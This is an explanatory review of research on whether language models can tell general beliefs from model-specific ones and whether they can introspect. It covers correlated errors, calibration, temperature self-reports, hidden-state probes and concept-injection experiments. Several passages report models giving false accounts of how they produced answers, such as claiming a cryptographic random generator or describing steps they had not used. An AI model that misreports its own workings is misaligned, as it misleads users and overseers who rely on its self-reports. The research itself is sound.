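# Whether AI systems can tell general knowledge from beliefs particular to one model

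## What the question means and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and many other organisations train their own models and regularly release new versions. Many answers are common to all of these models, but others vary with the text a model's developer collected, the version a user has open or, occasionally, how the hardware rounds numbers. Researchers, most of them since 2025, have been testing whether a model can tell these two kinds of answer apart. A model with this ability could warn a user that a different model might well answer differently.

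Suppose a model gives Canberra as the capital of Australia and 3 July as the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. It picks 53 when told to pick a number between 1 and 100. Would another model give the same answers?

Other models would almost certainly agree on Canberra, but probably not on the birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) put the birthday question three times to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and told it to answer only if it knew. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn, and a model whose training text mentioned it more often might have got it right. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B picked the number 53 four times out of four in an example from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025). No fact makes 53 the correct pick. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025)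 sampled a range of other models, whose favourite numbers between 1 and 100 were 37, 47 and 73.

### How a model comes to have its answers

In *pretraining*, the developer uses a large amount of text to adjust the model so that it gets better at predicting each next token (a word or part of one). This produces a *base model*, which does little besides continue text. Australia's capital appears so often that a model will learn it from any large collection of text, but a particular person's birthday appears rarely, and the model can't infer it from other facts about them. Kalai and colleagues derive from this that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Developers who collect different text will also capture different rare facts, which is one way a belief can end up in one model but not another.

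*Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations, human ratings and rewards for good answers. It changes what the model does when it has no good answer. Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise for those tests end up with models that guess. Post-training also makes a model's arbitrary choices less varied. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability that a model gives each whole number when asked for a random one, and compared 15 base models with their post-trained counterparts. The probabilities were less even after post-training in all 15 pairs. The base version of Google's Gemma-3-4b spread its probability fairly evenly over the numbers from 1 to 30, while the post-trained version put almost all of it on 17.

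Finally, the developer releases the model under a version name and runs it for users. The machines store each number in a limited number of binary digits. Two common 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16, round differently. Chips also add long sums in different orders, which can change the last digits of the total. (Quantization, which stores a model's numbers in even fewer digits, has the same kind of effect.) These differences are tiny and usually harmless.

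A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed once training ends, and they determine what the model computes from any prompt. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the weights again. When a model processes text, each of its successive layers computes a list of numbers for each token, called a *hidden state*. People can't interpret these numbers by looking at them, so researchers use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect some fact from hidden states. For example, in *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran trivia questions through a model, copied the hidden state at the last token of each question, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the model would answer correctly. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information,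 but not whether the model uses it.

### What it takes for a model to believe something

For this question, a belief can simply be a stable disposition to assert something and rely on it. A model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia if it gives that answer consistently across repeated runs and different wordings, and if its other answers fit, such as directing a traveller to Canberra to visit the national parliament. This definition doesn't depend on any view about consciousness or understanding.

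Even this thin notion of belief excludes a good deal. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays don't qualify, because the model was disposed to produce some date but not any particular one. A yes to a single statement is also weak evidence of belief. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) presented models with pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. Models often accepted both, because they leaned towards yes whatever the claim. Someone who had shown them only the false statement in a pair would have mistaken this habit of agreeing for a false belief.

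Preferences need the same care. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of numbers or names under 50 wordings of one question. Small changes in wording shifted some choices. All five models favored the larger of two numbers, choosing it 70 to 79% of the time. A first-position preference for names was strong only in Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose whichever name came first in 82% of cases, compared with 51 to 57% for the other four models. Llama's four picks of 53 all came under one wording, so they are only initial evidence of a stable preference.

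### Specific to a model, and at what level

A belief is *general*, or shared, if other capable, separately trained models give the same answer. To define a *model-specific* belief, let $A(q, T, v, p)$ be the answer to question $q$ from a model with training $T$, version $v$ and numerical precision $p$. The belief is model-specific if changing just one of $T$, $v$ or $p$ would change $A$ while $q$ and the rest of the prompt stay the same.

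The definition needs a limit on what may replace $T$, because a perverse developer could change any answer by filling the training text with false claims, such as that Sydney is the capital. The relevant alternative is another training run that a competent developer might have carried out. Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model just for a test, so researchers use other companies' models as stand-ins.

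Each level needs its own comparison. Ansari's numbers happen to cover all of them.

| Level | What changes | Comparison it needs | What Ansari found for random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's text and methods | Models from other families | From 1 to 10, the top pick is 7 in 28 of 33 post-trained set-ups; in the wider ranges no number leads in more than 42% |
| Version | The stage or release within one model line | Sibling versions | From 1 to 30, the top pick differs between base and post-trained version in 12 of 15 pairs |
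| Precision | Number format and the machine's arithmetic | The same weights in another format | The single most probable pick is the same on two machines in 117 of 125 cases |

Picking 7 looks as arbitrary as picking 53, yet most models pick 7. We therefore can't guess whether an answer is general from whether there is a reason for it. Whether it is general can also change when the question changes from "between 1 and 10" to "between 1 and 30".

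An answer can also be specific at one level and shared at another. Gemma-3-4b's top pick was 5 before post-training and 17 after, so 17 depends on the version. But the post-trained Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, picks 17 as well. To call Gemma's 17 "model-specific" without naming the comparison would be half wrong. (The version comparison isn't perfectly clean, either. Base models don't follow instructions, so Ansari had to show them two worked examples, which the post-trained models did not get.)

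Ansari's two machines differed in chip, software and number format, so the eight disagreements in the precision result cannot be attributed to the format alone. Each happened because two numbers were almost tied for first place, and a rounding difference decided between them, switching the answer completely.

Chance complicates all three comparisons because chatbots normally choose their words at random, according to probabilities they have computed. A single changed answer therefore proves nothing. Ansari avoided this problem by adding up the probability of each number directly from the model's calculations, which is possible only when the weights are public and there are few possible answers. Otherwise, researchers have to ask the same question many times and compare how often each answer appears.

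### Shared answers can be wrong

Neither definition requires a belief to be true, and models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

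Separately trained models can make the same mistake when they approach a problem in the same wrong way. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models worked through 198 problems, and on four of the problems they all agreed on an answer that was wrong according to the key. On one, about accelerating motion, every model used the same mistaken setup and got 2500 revolutions instead of 3536. Arithmetic slips would have led to different answers. Another of the four is barely an error, since the models gave the right quantity per mole instead of per gram.

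Gorbett and colleagues put the matter in a formula. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is then

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the errors are independent, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.25, the figure the study found for the models' text answers, the share doubles to 8%. Across the study's 15 models, both models in a pair accepted about 13% of false claims. Choosing the second model from a different family made little difference. When Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts from hidden states with one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type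 of probe, that share rose slightly.

Newer models behave similarly. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, among them Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%. Some of that overlap is luck, because each question had only three wrong options. Some of it comes from the questions themselves. Of the few that nearly every model missed, several referred to a document that the models never received, and one offered the option "thirty percent (10%)". Adding more models doesn't remove shared errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, though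 that is only 17 problems.

Models also make errors that they don't share. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different wrong titles. True answers that few models share are harder to establish. In the Colombian test, only one to three models answered each of 22 questions correctly. Those models may have picked up bits of law that the others had not, but fifteen models guessing blindly among four options would average nearly four correct answers per question, so luck could also explain the results.

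Open-ended requests often have no right answer, so similarity is harder to measure. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, converted answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compared them. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to one request share a topic and a format. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% still scored above 0.8. This makes the similarity scores considerably weaker evidence, but still some evidence, because pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. A simple count is more persuasive evidence of similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected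 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the metaphors used a river. Nobody collected human metaphors for comparison, so this may show only that the models learned a common metaphor.

When other model families stand in for a different training run, their agreement can make a belief look less dependent on training than it is. Model families draw on much of the same public text, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or the output of other models may have entered their training. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed.

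### Having the information, reporting it, and knowing that others differ

The question "can a model tell that its 53 is its own peculiarity?" treats three abilities as one, but a model may have one without the others.

The model must contain the relevant information. In the number example, it does, since a model that nearly always picks 53 computes a high probability for 53, which anyone with access to the weights can read off. The model must also be able to report this information, for example by predicting that it would pick 53 nearly every time. Finally, it must know that other models pick something else. Llama can't learn what Qwen and Gemini pick by examining itself, so it could know this only from text about them or from a guess about what models in general do.

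Gorbett and colleagues' results show that models' hidden states can carry information about truth that their text answers don't express. When probes on the hidden states replaced the text answers as judges, the rate of false claims that two judges both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. However, the researchers had trained the probes on labelled examples, which the models did not get.

A model's report about itself may also have little to do with what happened inside it. In the work that recorded Llama's four 53s, the model was then trained further to give more varied answers. The retrained model gave different numbers and described one as the output of a cryptographically strong random number generator. Writing an answer involves no such generator. The serving software does draw words at random, but from the uneven probabilities the model has computed. In the same passage, the model rejected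 42 as a common human choice. Its explanation combined general knowledge about how people pick numbers with a false account of how it had produced its own.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, call the more demanding kind of self-knowledge *individuated metacognition*. It is a model's capacity to judge what it can do, question by question and without working out the answer, in a way that is specific to that model and goes beyond any signal that models share. A model does not meet this standard just by being confident on easy questions and doubtful on hard ones, because easy questions are mostly easy for every model.

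### Calibration and discrimination

Many of the tests ask a model how confident it is and compare the reply with its results. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of success. When a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Usage varies. Moran and Whiting, for example, use "calibration" for the ranking property.

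Take a model that answers ten questions and gets six right, and imagine three ways in which it might state its confidence.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | Perfect | 0.5 |
| 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | Poor: average confidence is 91%, success 60% | 1 |
| 80% on five questions, of which four are right; 40% on the other five, of which two are right | Perfect | 0.71 |

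The first model's confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't indicate which answers are right. The second model is badly overconfident, but every answer it gives with 95% confidence is correct. For the third, there are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

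If a different model answers the same ten questions and gets the same six right, the first model's confidence predicts the other model's results exactly as well as its own, with the same calibration and AUC. A model could therefore score perfectly on both measures using only information about which questions are hard, and none about itself. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can show whether the first model's confidence reflects more than difficulty. The models that Ashuach and colleagues compared were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions, which would leave about two useful questions in ten.

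## What a fair test has to rule out

Comparison with other models can test more than confidence. It works for any fact that a model might know about itself, such as its favourite number or whether it will refuse a request. Model $M$ predicts the fact about itself, other models predict the same fact about $M$ from the same information, and the researcher takes the difference. If $s(P \to M)$ is the share of facts about $M$ that predictor $P$ gets right, then

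$$\text{self-advantage}(M) = s(M \to M) - \max_{P \neq M} s(P \to M).$$

Suppose $M$ correctly predicts 70% of its own number picks and the best of the other models predicts 64% of them. $M$'s self-advantage is then 6 percentage points. On questions like the capital of Australia, $M$ may predict all of its own answers, but so will the other models, and its self-advantage is zero.

A model can have a positive self-advantage without self-knowledge if it is better at predicting in general. Suppose model A correctly predicts 70% of the facts about itself and 70% of the facts about model B, while B predicts 60% of each. A's self-advantage is 10 points and B's is −10, although neither model predicts itself better than it predicts the other. Averaging the two values gives zero, which is correct here. The measure can also miss real self-knowledge, because a weak model could use inside information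 about itself and still predict itself less accurately than a much stronger model does.

The outsider can also be much simpler than a language model. Some of the most damaging results in this field come from small classifiers given only part of the prompt.

### How a model can be right without knowing itself

A model can give a correct self-report without inspecting its internal states in at least four ways. First, it may infer the answer from the prompt. If it is asked whether a sentence activated its representation of cruelty, it can check whether the sentence describes something cruel. Second, it may read its own output. After writing three paragraphs about bread, it can conclude that something is pushing it towards bread, as could anyone else who read them. Third, it may apply a rule that holds for all models, such as that an answer about an obscure person's birthday is probably wrong.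 Fourth, it may repeat a description it learned in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the standard design).

Models also have many human self-descriptions to imitate. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it had written it. Gemini said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, cite a less obvious case from earlier work. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly through a mechanism for sums near 92, but when asked for its method, it described intermediate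 steps it had not used.

### Guessing the temperature

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The model computes a score $z_i$ for each possible next token, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The model almost always picks the highest-scoring token at a low temperature $T$, but as $T$ rises it picks unlikely tokens more often and the text becomes strange. Whoever runs the model chooses $T$ for each conversation, so the training text can't contain the current value, and the prompt doesn't state it. This makes temperature an attractive test, because memorised descriptions of itself don't help a model work out the answer.

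Gemini Pro 1.0 mostly denied having a sampling temperature when Comșa and Shanahan asked about it directly. It did better when asked to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described the sentence as simple and factual, and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

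Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection. Under their deliberately lightweight definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state to the report. Here the temperature shaped the sentence, which led to the verdict. The model's account of writing the elephant poem fails the definition, because imitation of human writers explains it better than anything that happened in the model. The definition doesn't require the model to know its state in a way others can't. Comșa and Shanahan point to theories of human introspection on which people work out their own minds much as they do other people's, by interpreting behaviour. They offered the temperature reports as examples and did not measure how often such reports are right.

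Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that the definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly say whether they have a fever, and their body caused the reading, but they haven't introspected. Song and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives a model information about its internal states more reliably than any method open to an outsider who has no special knowledge of the situation and uses the same amount of computation or less. They reason that if an outside evaluator can find out the same thing with no more computation, the self-report is of no extra use.

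This is a version of what philosophers call *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) explains it with hunger, which you can feel but other people have to infer from your face or words. The paper's definition for language models requires that an observer who knows only the model's input and output cannot reliably recover the fact, while the model can because its internal states encode it. The definition does not consider how much computation this takes.

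Song and colleagues then tested what the temperature reports depend on. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*), at temperatures from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. Three of the four also reported "high" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

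A further experiment tested whether models judge their own temperature better than other models do. Each model judged its own temperature right after writing a sentence. Then all four models judged sentences by themselves and by the others, working from the prompt and the finished sentence. Self-judgement did no better than judgement by a different model, but neither beat chance, so the result is weak evidence either way. The models also made their self-judgements at the temperature in question, as high as 2, whereas the outside judges all ran at temperature 0, which may have put self-judgement at a disadvantage. The crazy sentences are stronger evidence, because they show that the reports follow the style of the text even when it doesn't match the temperature.

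### Labels made from hidden states

Li and colleagues chose a target that certainly lies inside the model. They ran short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour through Llama and Qwen models and averaged the hidden states at one layer over each sentence to get a list of numbers $\bar{h}$. They then measured how far $\bar{h}$ lay along a chosen direction $w$, and labelled the sentence 1 if $w \cdot \bar{h}$ was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Without telling the model what $w$ was, they showed it a series of labelled sentences and asked it to predict the label of a new one.

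Llama-3.1-8B did better with more examples. It did best when $w$ was the direction that separates moral from immoral sentences. It did less well, but still clearly above chance, on the directions along which the hidden states vary most. Accuracy fell for directions with less variation. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their own internal activity.

A direction that separates moral from immoral sentences produces labels that mostly match the morality of the sentences, which any reader can judge. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) removed this clue by randomly shuffling the moral labels before fitting the direction. This still gave a definite direction in the model's hidden states, which a model with access to those states could in principle have reported. But accuracy dropped almost to what it would be if the model always guessed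 the more common label. For the directions along which the hidden states vary most, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on *layer 0*, the numbers that represent each token before the model processes the sentence. With the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the model's own predictions.

The shuffled labels don't prove that models have no access to their hidden states. Li and colleagues claim that models have access to only some directions, and an arbitrary direction may not be among them. The layer-0 classifier raises a harder objection, because it matches the model's result with far less computation. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of introspection by Song and colleagues' standard.

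Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used a target closer to belief. They asked models factual questions while the prompt suggested a wrong answer, for example that the capital of France is New York, and measured which answer dominated the model's hidden states as it reasoned. To do this they copied a hidden state into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If the continuation mentioned Paris, that hidden state scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. They tried several insertion points, and a mention in any one of them was enough. The *belief dominance* of an answer $b$ during a response $g$ is the average score $\psi$ over all $L$ layers and all $|g|$ tokens of the response:

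$$\mathrm{BD}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_i\sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell, b).$$

"Belief" here means a representation that guides the current response, which is a weaker notion than a stable disposition to assert something. The measure still changes as expected with the prompt. In Gemma-3-27B, the dominance of the true answer minus that of the wrong answer had a median of 0.45 when the prompt suggested no answer, and −0.35 when it simply asserted the wrong one. Attributing the wrong answer to *Encyclopedia Britannica* lowered the median to −0.40, while attributing it to an anonymous Reddit post raised it to −0.22. Artificially strengthening one of the two representations steered the final answer in 67 to 85% of cases.

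Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then sorted the dominance values into three groups and asked the models to predict the group from 30 examples in the prompt. The models' accuracy was often well above chance. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the same groups, using only the layer-0 numbers for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". This input did not include the question or state that the prompt contained a false claim.

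| Accuracy in predicting the group | Llama-3-70B, true answer | Llama-3-70B, suggested answer | Gemma-3-27B, true answer | Gemma-3-27B, suggested answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier given the subject and the suggested answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier given the true and the suggested answer | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

The comparison was uneven, because the classifiers could learn from as many as 450 examples and the models had 30. But the original conclusion is still unsupported, because two names are enough to predict the labels about as well as the models do. A model's success therefore isn't evidence that it used its hidden states. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up how often the names appear in text. If so, a model could score well using the general belief that models tend to stick to famous facts and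 abandon obscure ones.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also found that strengthening one belief inside the model changed its predictions about its own belief dominance, which shows that the belief's representation influences the prediction. But if the model predicts dominance from the names in the question, disturbing its representation of a name would also change the prediction.

Experiments on *controlling* hidden states have the same weakness. Li and colleagues asked models to write a new sentence that would earn label 1, and the hidden states moved in the requested direction. A model can do this by writing about something kind. Aoki and colleagues therefore made the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, gave it only a score computed from its hidden states, and asked it to maximise that score. In the examples they plotted, the hidden states drifted the same way whether the score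 rewarded that direction, rewarded the opposite one or was random. Some settings showed statistically significant control, but the effects were small and differed between models and datasets.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) separates the possible explanations further by having a different model write the sentences. The tested model then can't use its own hidden states to choose sentences that raise its score. If the score still changes, either the writer is following clues in the conversation or the tested model is changing how it processes the text. As its title indicates, the study found only limited control.

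### Injecting a concept

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided clues in the text by changing the model's internal state directly. To obtain a vector for a concept such as bread, the researcher records the hidden states while the model processes text about bread and subtracts the hidden states for neutral text. Adding the resulting vector $v$ to the hidden state at one layer, with strength $\alpha$, gives

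$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Lindsey's prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so another model reading it could only guess. Lindsey also requires the model to report the injection before it has written anything that would reveal the concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, at the best layer and strength. Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread'* (2026) reports no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be up to about 3%. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail, that the situation is unlike anything in ordinary use, and that the models may have made up details, such as the injected thought feeling "overly intense".

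Another of Lindsey's experiments didn't mention injections. Lindsey wrote the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked whether the model had meant it. Claude Opus 4.1 called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the bread vector to the hidden states just before that word, the model accepted the word as its own. The visible text was identical in both cases, so the difference must have come from the model's earlier internal state.

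#### Does the model detect an injection, or only that something is odd?

In Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual exactly when someone had injected a concept. Singh and colleagues separated the two with a "gaslight" condition. They injected nothing, but a line in the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but also often reported an injection in the gaslight trials. Given a choice between "changed prompt", "changed activations" and "no change", Llama performed near chance and tended to choose "changed activations", while Qwen strongly preferred "no change". Gemma-3-27B also passed the original test and failed this one.

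A general sensitivity to oddness would explain all of this. But to pass the three-way test, the model must know where a thought came from as well as notice it. Singh and colleagues concede that a genuine monitor might register what is in its state but not how it got there. The failure is striking because the model could have recognised every gaslight trial just by reading the prompt.

An injection may also simply make the model more inclined to say yes. *Introspection or entropy?* tests whether injection also raises the probability of "yes" on unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models don't meet its conditions for introspection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found little of this bias on plain questions but a good deal on questions that resembled the injection prompt. At many layers, Qwen3-235B said yes as often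 when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at a layer that avoided this problem, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At such layers, it said yes more often than this about its own injections, so some of the effect remains, though much less than the raw detection rate suggests.

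Lederman and Mahowald's main finding is that models often detected an injected concept but misidentified it. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 4 and 54% of the injections but named the right concept in only 1 to 14% of cases. These figures exclude incoherent answers, which strong injections often cause. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. The wrong answers don't resemble the injected concepts, but they should if the models could perceive what was injected.

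The correct answers may not reflect perception either, because adding a bread vector makes a model more likely to say "bread" anyway. Consistent with this, correct naming dropped sharply when Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Placing the concept word earlier in the conversation also improved naming more than detection. They conclude that the models detect that something happened and then guess the concept. Neither model raised a false alarm in the control trials, but there were only 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so their actual false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. False alarms at those rates could explain all the detections at layers with 4% detection, but only a small share at layers with 54%.

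*Latent Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that information about an injected concept can reach a model's output. The answers of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied that there had been an injection, although its middle layers leaned towards yes. Accurate information in the prompt about how such introspection might work raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The mutual information between nine injected concepts and the concepts the researchers recovered rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, where perfect recovery would give $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. Lederman and Mahowald object that the method doesn't clearly separate recognition of a concept from the injection itself making the word more likely.

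#### Evidence for a real mechanism

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the reports to a two-stage circuit in Gemma-3-27B. Some features in later layers, called gates, promote the answer "no" by default. Features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, respond to injections and suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes". Different concepts activate different carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate machinery in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's behavioural results.

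The circuit is more than a single direction that happens to make the model agreeable. If it were only that, adding a vector and subtracting it could not both trigger a detection. Macar and colleagues found that steering from either concept towards the other triggered a detection for 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts they tried.

The ability comes from post-training. Gemma's base version reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42% of trials that didn't, so it wasn't detecting anything. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B published a snapshot after each stage of training. The first snapshot that detected injections with almost no false alarms came after *direct preference optimisation*, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Other parts of post-training seem to hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's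 hidden states that produces refusals, detection rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect a model's trained habit of denying that it has thoughts.

In *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026), Shiller repeated a year's worth of these experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors account for much of what looks like introspection, which generally undermines the case for it. The post allows for exceptions, most plausibly the leading companies' own models, but outsiders can't inject anything into those. Shiller argues that researchers with access now need to show that their models are different. The circuit in Gemma makes it hard to dismiss detection as noise, but the evidence so far better supports a mechanism that responds to many kinds of disturbance than one that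 lets the model observe its own thoughts.

### Is privileged access enough?

Whether such an alarm counts as introspection depends on the definition. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some people who study humans link introspection closely to consciousness, while others consider it an illusion. The definitions for language models also differ, as follows.

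| Definition | What a self-report needs | Temperature reports | Injection reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Accuracy, and a causal link from the state to the report | Count when accurate | Count when accurate |
| Song and colleagues | More reliability than an outsider could get at the same or lower computing cost | Don't count | Count if they beat such an outsider |
| Lindsey | Accuracy, a causal link that doesn't run through the model's own output, and an internal representation of the state *as* a state | Don't count | Meet every condition but the last, for which the evidence is indirect |
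| Singh and colleagues | Privileged access and a second-order representation | Don't count | Have privileged access; the rest is open |

A *second-order representation* is a representation of another representation. The thought "bread" is first-order, while "I am having a thought about bread" is second-order. Lindsey shows why the difference might matter. Suppose someone stimulates a model so that it is more likely to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and completes the sentence with "love". The report is accurate and has an internal cause, but the model recognised nothing until it had said the word. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, since being more likely to say "love" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes".

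Singh and colleagues think this remedy is not enough. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state passed some threshold. It would detect injections reliably, through an internal route that outsiders lack, without representing its own state as anything. They add that everything a language model does depends on its hidden states, including judging whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. Even a model that predicts its own behaviour better than others do, as some fine-tuned models can, might simply be running through the task and using the result as its prediction. To establish more than this, Singh and colleagues want experiments in which the first-order and second-order explanations predict different results, and evidence from the model's internals. Macar and colleagues' circuit begins to provide the internal evidence,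 but gates that produce "no" until something disturbs them are not obviously different from an elaborate threshold.

Song and colleagues argue that privileged access is enough because it makes reports useful. In their view, a report is worth having, however it was produced, if people learn something from it that they couldn't have found out as easily another way. They admit that their definition has odd consequences, since a shortcut for reading the value of a single neuron would qualify, and they suggest excluding such low-level states.

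*Introspection in LLMs* argues, by contrast, that even the ban on a model using its own output is too strict, because little thinking fits into the computation of a single token and people don't face such a limit when they reflect. On this view, the difficulty of telling direct knowledge from inference is a measurement problem and shouldn't shape the definition of introspection. Measuring the self-advantage avoids part of this disagreement. A tester can let the model reason aloud at any length, give the outsider the same text, and see which does better.

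Privileged access matters more than second-order representation for separating general beliefs from model-specific ones. A user who wants to know whether another model would answer differently needs a reliable warning, and a warning from a threshold is as good as any other. Second-order representation matters if the warning has to work in new situations, because a threshold that responds to injected vectors may not respond to a false belief the model acquired in training. However, neither property gives a model information about what other models would answer.

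### A checklist of controls

- Have other models predict the same fact from the same text and with similar effort, and report the self-advantage along with the raw accuracy.
- Make every model predict every other model, so that a generally better predictor doesn't pass for one that knows itself.
- Include enough cases on which the models differ.
- Train a cheap classifier on the prompt alone. If it does as well as the model, the prompt was enough.
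- Vary the fact while the visible text stays fixed, and vary the style and topic while the fact stays fixed. The report should follow the fact.
- Take the report before the model has written anything revealing, or show the outsider everything it has written.
- Choose facts that the model can't have memorised, or change its internal state and check that the report changes too.
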